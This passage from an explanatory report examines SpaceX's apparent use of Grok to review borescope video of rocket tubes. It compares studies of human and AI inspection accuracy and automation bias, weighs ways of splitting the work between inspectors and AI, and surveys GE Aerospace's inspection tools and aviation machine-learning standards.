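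With these advantages, a model could score 99.9% on SpaceX's tubes and much lower on general benchmarks. In Megahed and Chen's results, the same method worked much better on some products than on others. Jev correctly judged all 78 pictures of metal pans, but only 75% of the pictures of plastic coming out of a 3D printer, where it missed 40% of the defects. Only 39 of the pans were defective, so Jev's true miss rate on defective pans could still be almost 8%.

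A model's accuracy in one factory may also fall over time. Megahed and Chen took their pictures from tasks with fairly stable conditions and do not know how well their method would work as lighting and equipment changed over months. SpaceX redesigns its hardware often, and each new tube, weld process or camera could make Grok's instructions or training out of date. Engineers could check for this by keeping a few tubes with known objects inside and filming them again after every change. They could use the same tubes to check whether a new version of Grok still finds everything the old one did.

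## Trials of people against AI, and of people with AI

In Dontchev's comparison, people and Grok reviewed the same borescope video. Researchers had rarely used this design in factories. When Aust and Pons (2022) compared people with machines on jet engine blades in *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, they found only one earlier study of that kind in industrial inspection. That study used small steel cylinders, and the inspectors did better than the machine, which found most of the faults but was inconsistent about which ones to reject.

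### People and machines on the same engine blades

Aust and Pons first tested 50 workers at an engine repair shop on borescope stills and photographs of blades. They then gave the same pictures to software, and compared the workers' inspections of real blades with a 3D scanner's.

| Task | People's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Time per blade (people, machine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borescope stills | 63.8% | 47.4% (prototype AI) | 21 s, 0.025 s |
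| Photographs of single blades | 76.2% | 48.8% (conventional image processing) | 15 s, 0.2 s |
| Blades held in the hand | 84.0% | 100% (3D scanner) | 22 s, 55 s |

The borescope AI found none of the bent blades and about half as many nicks and dents as people did, but it found tears about as well as they did. It did poorly on dimly lit blades and on defects near the corners of the picture. It raised half as many false alarms as people did.

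These scores are dated, since they come from one commercial prototype tested by early 2022, and the researchers did not know how it worked. The test used only about 20 borescope stills, so each one was worth about five percentage points. Using stills also removed one of the software's main advantages. In a real inspection, the camera records 30 to 60 frames of each blade as it rotates past, and software can examine all of them, while a person may take in only every fifth. Grok is a much newer model and reviews video.

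The scanner was already better than people in 2022. It measured each blade's shape and compared it with that of an undamaged blade, so its results did not depend on interpreting glare or stains. But it can't scan blades inside an assembled engine, and it wouldn't work inside a long tube either.

### Factory studies from 2026

More recent factory studies do not always test people on the same task as the AI. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot arm with a camera that inspects kitchen extractor hoods on a working assembly line. Its AI was about 85% accurate at detecting defects, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods. Without a score for people on the same hoods, readers cannot tell whether the AI improves on human inspection.

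In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026), Szklarzewski, George and colleagues tested 19 anomaly detectors on pictures of shiny metal parts already labeled "good" or "reject". They also used the detectors to check the labels. If at least six detectors flagged a part labeled "good", the researchers marked it for an expert to re-examine. SpaceX could likewise have an expert re-examine tubes that people cleared but Grok flagged.

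People and AI answered the same kinds of question in the MMAD benchmark. *AD-Copilot* (2026) reports that a small model trained for inspection averaged 82.3%, which is between the scores of ordinary people and experts.

### When factory workers see the AI's verdict

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of showing an AI's conclusions to 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker judged pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about ten seconds for each. The workers were randomly split into two groups. One group saw only a quality score from the AI, while the other also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the AI had detected something unusual.

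The researchers reported hit rates and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of good boards passed. The false alarm rates below are calculated from these two figures.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Workers who saw the score | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Workers who saw the score and the heatmap | 93.0% | 0.4% |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI on both measures. The AI made five mistakes (two misses and three false alarms). These workers overruled 86.4% of its wrong verdicts, which corrected about four of the five, but they overruled 6.5% of its 195 right verdicts, which introduced about 13 new mistakes. Workers with the heatmap corrected nearly all five and introduced about three.

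Even with the heatmap, workers found no more defects than the AI did alone. They caught nearly every defect that the AI had missed, but they must have passed about two of the 26 that it had found. If the factory had rejected every board that either the worker or the AI rejected, it would have missed almost none of the 28 defective boards and wrongly rejected about four of the 172 good ones.

The experiment had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the AI made the workers better. The correction rates are also based on only five mistakes. Still, as AI improves, reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct and more right verdicts they could wrongly overrule. If Grok gives one wrong verdict in 1,000, a reviewer who overrules 1.4% of its right verdicts, as the heatmap group did, would introduce about 14 mistakes for each one they could correct.

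People may also look less carefully when a machine has checked first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others believed that a robot had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. The marks were correct for the first three quarters, then left out five defects in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students checking after the robot found 3.3.

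Both groups spent about the same time on each picture and uncovered about the same area of it. The researchers suggest that students who trusted the robot looked at the defects without really taking them in. A less attentive second check was still useful. The robot's marks and the student together accounted for about 98% of the 96 defects in the experiment, while students working alone found about 80%.

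The problem may be worse when people check the work of a very good machine. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) summarises earlier experiments on pairs of people, which did not find that people slackened when their partner was only moderately reliable. Some worked harder when their partner was poor. If 1% of tubes contain an object and Grok misses one object in 1,000, there would be one miss in every 100,000 videos. A person rechecking 40 videos every working day would come across a miss about once in ten years.

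In the extractor hood factory, eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the part 82% less often once the AI was inspecting it. The researchers count this as a lighter workload, but it also gave operators fewer chances to notice what the AI missed.

### A randomised trial in breast-cancer screening

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer also search large numbers of mostly normal images for something rare. The largest trial of people working with AI, the Swedish MASAI trial, was in their field. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* calls it the first completed randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening.

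*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

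The researchers measured misses by counting interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they did. The estimated rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening did find a higher share of cancers with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

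The trial supports the idea that a company can cut human review while finding more problems. The control group's figures imply that roughly seven in 1,000 women had cancer, which is about the rate of foreign objects in the made-up examples above. In both jobs, reviewers work from recorded images, and a miss usually does much more harm than a false alarm.

The comparison with rocket parts breaks down in other ways:

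- At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it provides no evidence about AI that clears cases alone.
- Cancers grow, and some grow very slowly. The trial's figures imply that the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. A chip in a tube is there from the start, so each extra find leaves one fewer object in the hardware.
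- Nobody can plant tumours in patients to test a radiologist, but SpaceX can plant chips in tubes. It can also open a suspicious tube and settle the question the same day.
- A mammogram is a still image taken in a standard position. A borescope video depends on where the operator pointed the camera.
- Two radiologists found 73.8% of cancers in the control group, while SpaceX's figure for people is 94%. Its figure for Grok is much further ahead of people, in terms of misses, than the AI group was in the trial.

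### Automation bias among radiologists

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict when one's own judgement would have been better. Dratsch and colleagues measured it by showing 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists, along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

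| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The results show how badly people can do when a product misleads them, but not how often a real product would do so, because the suggestions were invented and 30% of the last 40 were wrong.

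Warning people about an AI system's unreliability may not stop them from relying on it too much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

Automation bias doesn't make AI advice harmful overall. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes an experiment on reading X-rays in which participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, advice would help on average as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8)). Students gained 13.0 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so their threshold would be about 42%. Most AI models in use are right far more often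 than that. In medicine more broadly, 76 of the 87 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that compared people with and without AI reported positive results.

But people who use an AI can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In a workplace experiment on a task other than inspection, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports that every worker improved after seeing advice from an AI that was 85% accurate, but only 24.7% of workers became more accurate than the AI. That share fell to 18.5% when a human resources specialist could see how much workers relied on the AI. An inspector who worries about seeming dependent on Grok might similarly overrule it too often.

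*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) found that people's performance at matching faces dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that people overrely on AI less when they reach their own verdict before seeing the AI's. An inspector working this way would have to watch the whole video, so using the AI would save no time.

### Four ways to divide the work

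SpaceX could let Grok decide alone, use it as a second reader, have it remove the clean cases, or ask a person to check what it flags. To compare these options, suppose SpaceX films a million tubes, 10,000 of which contain an object. As before, people find 94% of objects and wrongly flag 1% of clean tubes, while Grok finds 99.9% and wrongly flags 0.1%. For now, suppose their errors are independent.

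| Arrangement | Videos people watch | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000,000 | 600 |
| Grok alone | 0 | 10 |
| Grok as second reader | 1,000,000 | about 1 |
| Grok removes the clean cases | about 109,000 | about 600 |
| A person checks only Grok's alarms | about 11,000 | about 310 |

When Grok inspects the tubes without a reviewer, it misses ten objects, which stay in the hardware unless a later inspection or test finds them. Technicians also open about 990 clean tubes because nobody checks Grok's alarms first.

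**Grok as second reader.** A person and Grok each review every video, and technicians open the tube if either flags it. Each can catch objects the other misses, so this arrangement leaves the fewest objects behind, but it also costs the most. Technicians would open about 10,900 clean tubes, nearly all because of the person's false alarms. Of the tubes that only the person flagged, about one in 1,000 would contain an object.

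**Grok removes the clean cases.** Here Grok clears only the tubes with the lowest scores, and a person decides about the rest. Suppose a cautious threshold lets it clear 90% of the clean tubes and one of the 10,000 that contain an object. Nobody would review that one again, and the person would miss about 600 (6%) of the 9,999 objects that Grok passed on. People might do somewhat better than 94% on this footage, because about one video in eleven would contain an object instead of one in 100. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this kind of sorting may unconsciously change how readily radiologists report cancer.

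**A person checks only the alarms.** Grok flags about 11,000 tubes and marks where it found something, so the person only has to judge the marked spot. If people judge a real object correctly 97% of the time once they have noticed it, they would dismiss about 300 real ones. The ten that Grok never flagged would also be missed, because no person would see them. The person can also dismiss false alarms, which saves technicians from opening clean tubes.

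The last two arrangements leave more objects behind than Grok alone because they give the final decision to the less reliable reviewer. On these assumptions, if Grok flags a tube and a person independently watches the whole video and sees nothing, the tube still has about a 38% chance of containing an object. SpaceX could avoid most of these extra misses by not letting anyone dismiss an alarm based on the same footage. A technician could instead film the spot again from another angle or open the tube.

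MASAI combined two of these approaches. One radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI selected which ones needed a second. SpaceX could do something similar by having one person watch every video and a second person watch those with the highest scores. This would save less time than letting Grok clear tubes alone, but a person could still catch what it missed.

### Errors that people and AI share

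The second-reader figure is probably too optimistic, for the same reason as with two inspectors: some objects are hard for both. The earlier formula extends to any two reviewers:

share of objects both miss = first miss rate × second miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two reviewers tend to miss the same objects. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 objects are hard to see, and all ten of Grok's misses are among them. If people miss 80% of the hard objects, they would find only two of Grok's ten misses, not nine. The pair would leave eight objects behind, only two fewer than Grok alone, even though people would find 94% of all objects.

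People and AI make the same errors more often on some tasks than on others. In Aust and Pons's experiments, both people and software had difficulty with nicks and dents on borescope stills. But their image-processing software found every curled blade tip in the photographs, while people missed 11%. The Siemens workers with heatmaps corrected nearly all of the AI's mistakes, which suggests that a missing component was obvious to them once they looked. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions, those with heatmaps corrected 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts, while those who saw only the score corrected 57.7%. The heatmap still made the radiologists more accurate overall, mainly because they overruled fewer of the AI's correct verdicts.

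Training can increase the overlap between Grok's errors and those of human inspectors. If Grok learned from inspectors' old verdicts, it may have learned to pass the same marks they wrongly passed.

A comparison can also easily leave out shared errors. If engineers open only the tubes on which Grok and people disagree, they will never find an object that both missed, and they will overestimate both hit rates. In the example with the hard objects, they would count only two of Grok's ten misses and calculate a hit rate of 99.98%. To find the other eight, they would have to plant objects in the tubes used for the test or open a random sample of the tubes that both had cleared.

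## AI inspection in aerospace factories and repair shops

AI was already helping technicians inspect jet engines before SpaceX began using Grok to review borescope video. The table compares SpaceX's system with four from the American engine maker GE Aerospace, which developed two of them with Waygate. GE's systems examine parts from engines in service, so they look for defects such as cracks, dents and corrosion rather than foreign objects.

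| System | Part | Sensor | AI's task | Person's task | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-light robots | Turbine disks | Scanners on two robot arms | Helps collect and analyse images | Programs the robots and makes the disposition | None |
| Compressor defect recognition | Compressors | Video borescope | Marks possible defects | Steers the borescope and judges the marks | Recall up 33.6% and precision up 13.5% on an earlier model |
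| Blade Inspection Tool | Turbine blades | Camera | Suggests which images to review | Takes the images and judges them | Inspection time halved |
| Guided borescope templates | Turbine blades | Video borescope | Helps the inspector get the right views | Steers the borescope and judges the blades | None |
| SpaceX's use of Grok | Tubes | Borescope | Reviews video for foreign objects | Steers the borescope; any part in the review is unclear | 99.9%, against 94% for people |

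### GE Aerospace's white-light robots

A high-pressure turbine disk is the nickel-alloy wheel that holds the blades just behind a jet engine's combustion chamber. It spins so fast that if it broke, the pieces could tear through the engine's casing. So during an overhaul, an inspector checks the whole surface for dents, scratches, corrosion and fretting (wear from two parts rubbing together).

Sam Blazek, who leads this work at GE, used to inspect parts by hand with a flashlight and a mirror. He said that staring at the same part for 8 to 12 hours a day could make an inspector's head hurt, and that interpretations varied from one inspector to another (Norris, *We Spy With Our Little Eyes*, 2024).

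GE's engineers spent five years developing robots to take over the tiring part. The first ones started work in autumn 2024 at a GE repair centre near Cincinnati, according to Norris's *Dance of the White Light Robots* (2026). An inspection has four steps:

1. A technician mounts the disk in a workstation with two robot arms that carry white-light scanners.
2. The arms move over the entire surface and reach into the disk's interior, following movements that people have planned. The technician can do another job in the meantime.
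3. The system records the disk's serial number, gives each dent, crack or other anomaly a numerical value, and adds the results to the part's history.
4. An inspector examines the results on a screen and decides whether to accept, repair or reject the disk.

The first version took separate pictures and stitched them together. GE then switched to line-scan cameras, which build up an image strip by strip and give the inspector something closer to a video. GE plans to use the recordings to train inspectors, and hopes precise maps of the damage will make cleaning and repairs easier to automate.

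At GE, robots collect the images and a person makes the final judgement, while at SpaceX a person collects the video and Grok reviews it. This difference is partly due to the hardware. A disk outside its engine is rigid and open, so a robot can follow the same path on every disk of that design and film all of it. That would be much harder inside a long, bent tube.

Checking for loose debris is also a simpler task to give a machine than judging damage. A loose chip in a propellant tube has to come out whatever its size, so the reviewer mainly has to decide whether one is there. A scratch on a disk may be harmless or repairable, and scrapping a good disk is expensive, so the inspector needs to know how much damage is acceptable.

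According to Norris's 2024 article, aircraft inspection will always be too crucial to automate completely. GE has not published evidence that would settle the matter. Neither article gives a hit rate, a false alarm rate or an inspection time. Neither makes clear whether the inspector studies the whole surface or only the anomalies the software has marked. If the inspector studies only the anomalies, GE already relies on software to clear most of each disk.

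### AI in borescope inspections

The compressor tool is the most similar to SpaceX's system because it also searches borescope video. A jet engine's high-pressure compressor squeezes air before it reaches the combustion chamber, and inspecting the compressor is one of the most time-consuming jobs in engine maintenance. The inspector steers a Waygate borescope while the software marks possible defects. GE planned to use the tool on the GEnx and LEAP engine families (Alhart, 2024, *GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope*).

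The 33.6% rise in recall is hard to interpret without the earlier model's recall. If the increase is relative, the earlier model found at most 75% of defects, since recall cannot exceed 100%. Starting from 50%, recall would rise to 67% and missed defects would fall by a third, while starting from 70%, it would rise to 94% and missed defects would fall by more than three quarters.

Alhart also reports that false alerts fell by more than 13%, but this does not follow from a 13.5% rise in precision. For example, if the earlier model found 60 of 100 defects in a set of videos and half its alerts were false, it raised 60 false alerts. The new model would find about 80 defects with a precision of 57%, so it would raise about 61 false alerts, slightly more than before, even though a larger share of its alerts would be real.

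The Blade Inspection Tool has been in use for longer. Technicians photograph turbine blades with it, and AI helps them choose which images to review. In February 2025, GE Aerospace (2025) reported that it had used the tool on the GEnx engine for about three years. It said these inspections took half as long as standard borescope inspections and were more accurate, but gave no figure for accuracy. More than a dozen repair shops and customers that service the LEAP engine were then receiving a version for that engine.

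The tool saves time partly by helping technicians choose images. But if the AI passes over the only image that shows a crack, the technician may never see it. The improvement in accuracy is for technicians working with the AI, so it doesn't show how well the AI would do alone.

GE and Waygate's newest product, released in April 2026, helps inspectors capture images for review. Its templates guide them through a borescope examination of GEnx turbine blades. The screen shows an example of the correct image, with an overlay for lining up the real one. According to Aviation Week, the templates also recommend which tip to fit to the borescope. The software labels the images automatically and helps measure any damage, but the inspector still judges each blade. GE Aerospace (2026) expects more consistent images and faster training of new technicians, but has not reported how much either has improved.

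SpaceX could benefit from similar software that alerts the inspector to an unfilmed weld while the probe is still in the tube. Even a better version of Grok could not find objects that the camera never filmed.

The start-up ArcheanX is also developing an inspection system. It combines AI and video with lidar, which measures distances with a laser, to make aircraft inspections faster and more accurate, according to Aviation Week's *One MRO AI Tech Startup’s Quest To Extend A Foray*. Measuring a surface's shape can help tell a dent from a stain, which video alone may not do.

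### What is new at SpaceX

AI is an established tool for examining borescope video. SpaceX's case is different because the company uses a general multimodal model and has published a score for people alongside the AI's.

GE and Waygate built their tools for particular parts, and adapting them to other parts takes work. In October 2024, when the Blade Inspection Tool was already in use on the GEnx, GE was still finalising plans for the LEAP version and developing another for the GE9X, a newer engine (GE Aerospace, 2024). A general model could be faster to adapt. If SpaceX redesigned a tube, it might only have to give Grok new instructions and some video of clean tubes, then test the result.

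However, a general model is harder to keep constant. An update that makes Grok better at writing software could make it worse at spotting small chips. Since SpaceX owns Grok, it can keep using one version for inspections until it has tested the next, which an outside customer might not be able to do.

The human score is the more unusual part of SpaceX's result. SpaceX reported how well people and Grok did on the same footage, which helps a factory manager decide whether to replace a human reviewer. GE, by contrast, compared its compressor software with older software, and it gave no numbers to support its claim that its blade tool is more accurate than a standard inspection.

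The results do not show that Grok is better than GE's tools. A cracked compressor blade and a chip in a tube are different targets, and nobody has published a test of both systems on the same video.

### What launch customers can require

NASA and the US Space Force buy launches from SpaceX for astronauts, scientific spacecraft and military satellites. Both examine a rocket's design, its flight record and the company's processes before they trust it with their most valuable missions. They can also write binding requirements into their contracts with SpaceX. Whether SpaceX had to notify either of them before using Grok on rockets for their missions depends on those contracts.

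None of the standards described earlier sets a passing score for foreign object searches, so NASA or the Space Force could either accept Grok under those standards or ask for much stronger evidence.

AS9100 is more relevant to record-keeping. It builds on ISO 9001, whose 2015 edition requires that a company can trace who authorised a product's release. Under such a rule, Grok could review all the video, but a person would still have to take responsibility for the hardware. That person might sign for a tube without watching its video, so a signature does not guarantee a second review.

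Bouchard (2026) says in *What the SpaceX acquisition of xAI means for industrial robotics* that AI in rocket factories will also need a record of the data behind each decision, approval of each model version, explanations of its outputs, and human sign-off where the risk is high. Bouchard runs Flexxbotics, which sells software for automated factories and could profit from such demands. The list is still a sensible starting point, but it is an industry opinion, not a set of official requirements.

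Records for a tube that Grok has cleared would include the video, the version of Grok, its instructions, the result and the name of whoever accepted it. If an object turned up later, engineers could run the video through Grok again to find out whether the camera had failed to capture the object or Grok had failed to detect it. They could then check other tubes that the same version had cleared.

Explanations are a weaker safeguard because an explanation of why a tube is clean is hard to check without watching the video. A customer would learn more from a blind test, in which its own engineers hide objects in tubes without telling SpaceX how many or where. The test would also show how much the person steering the borescope missed.

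### The FAA's limited role

The FAA supervises aircraft much more closely than rockets. It approves the design and production of civil aircraft and their engines, and only authorised people can approve an engine's return to service after maintenance. GE's borescope templates accordingly follow the tasks in the aircraft maintenance manual. An AI that helps an inspector fits into this system more easily than one that replaces the inspector, which may be partly why GE leaves the final decision to people.

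The FAA licenses commercial rocket launches, mainly to protect the public. It examines systems whose failure could endanger people, but it does not certify a rocket's design and production as it does an airliner's. SpaceX therefore probably did not need the FAA's permission to use Grok to review borescope videos.

The FAA's handling of Starship shows its concern with public safety. In 2022, it predicted that launches would have a "minor or minimal" effect on air traffic, according to ProPublica. In January 2025, after the rocket's upper stage broke up over the Caribbean, the agency grounded Starship until SpaceX had investigated the cause, according to Fortune's *U.S. grounds SpaceX’s Starship rocket after part of it exploded* (2025).

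If Grok missed a foreign object and it destroyed a rocket, the FAA could order the same kind of investigation, but outsiders might learn little from it. Vogell and Philip (2026) write in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* that a federally required report on one of the 2025 Starship explosions became public only after ProPublica obtained it from the FAA, and that it was heavily redacted.

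### Machine-learning standards and rules

Aviation authorities and standards bodies are working on how to show that machine learning is safe enough to use. None of the main documents was a binding rule by late 2026:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's statement of concerns and taxonomy | Published in 2021 and 2024 | Information only |
| SAE and EUROCAE's standard for machine learning | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | None yet |
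| EASA's first AI proposal | Comments closed in March; responses pending in September | None yet |
| EASA's second AI proposal | Still to come in September | None yet |
| EASA's AI concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August | Guidance |

The work is difficult because established methods for aviation software require engineers to write down what a program has to do, then trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the functions of a machine-learning system as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". No line of the code that runs Grok defines a metal chip, so engineers have to rely much more on the training data and on tests.

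SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee's first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), outlines what a standard for machine learning in safety-critical systems would need. SAE International's 2024 report of the same name classifies AI technologies and expressly offers no safety guidance.

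The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting in August 2025 that they aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the target as the end of 2026. Companion documents with practical examples and advice on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, are due in June 2027. "ARP" stands for aerospace recommended practice, so a company will have to follow the standard only if a contract or an authority requires it.

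The committee's standard may not apply to factory inspection. The committee writes for machine learning in aircraft and in ground systems such as air traffic control, and software that checks a part before flight is a manufacturing tool, not aircraft equipment. An engineer could still borrow methods from the standard, such as ways to check that test data represents real conditions.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first AI proposal on 10 November 2025, according to EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, a binding law, and sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, including how to assure an AI system, how people work with it, and ethics. The group that helped draft it included the FAA, Boeing and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. In 2024, the FAA published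 its own roadmap for assuring the safety of AI, which is a plan, not a regulation.

Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that EASA had promised a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), it had not appeared by September, when the agency was still working through comments on the first. EASA's plan for the rules lists approved production organisations among those affected, so the rules could eventually apply to factories that make aircraft parts, but not to SpaceX's rockets, which EASA does not regulate.

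EASA's three levels of AI still help describe what SpaceX may have done. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works together with one, and Level 3 is advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent. EASA's first proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. Grok would fall within those levels if an inspector confirmed every result. If Grok clears tubes alone, its role is closer to Level 3, which EASA has so far explored only in the draft concept paper it released in June (EASA, 2026).
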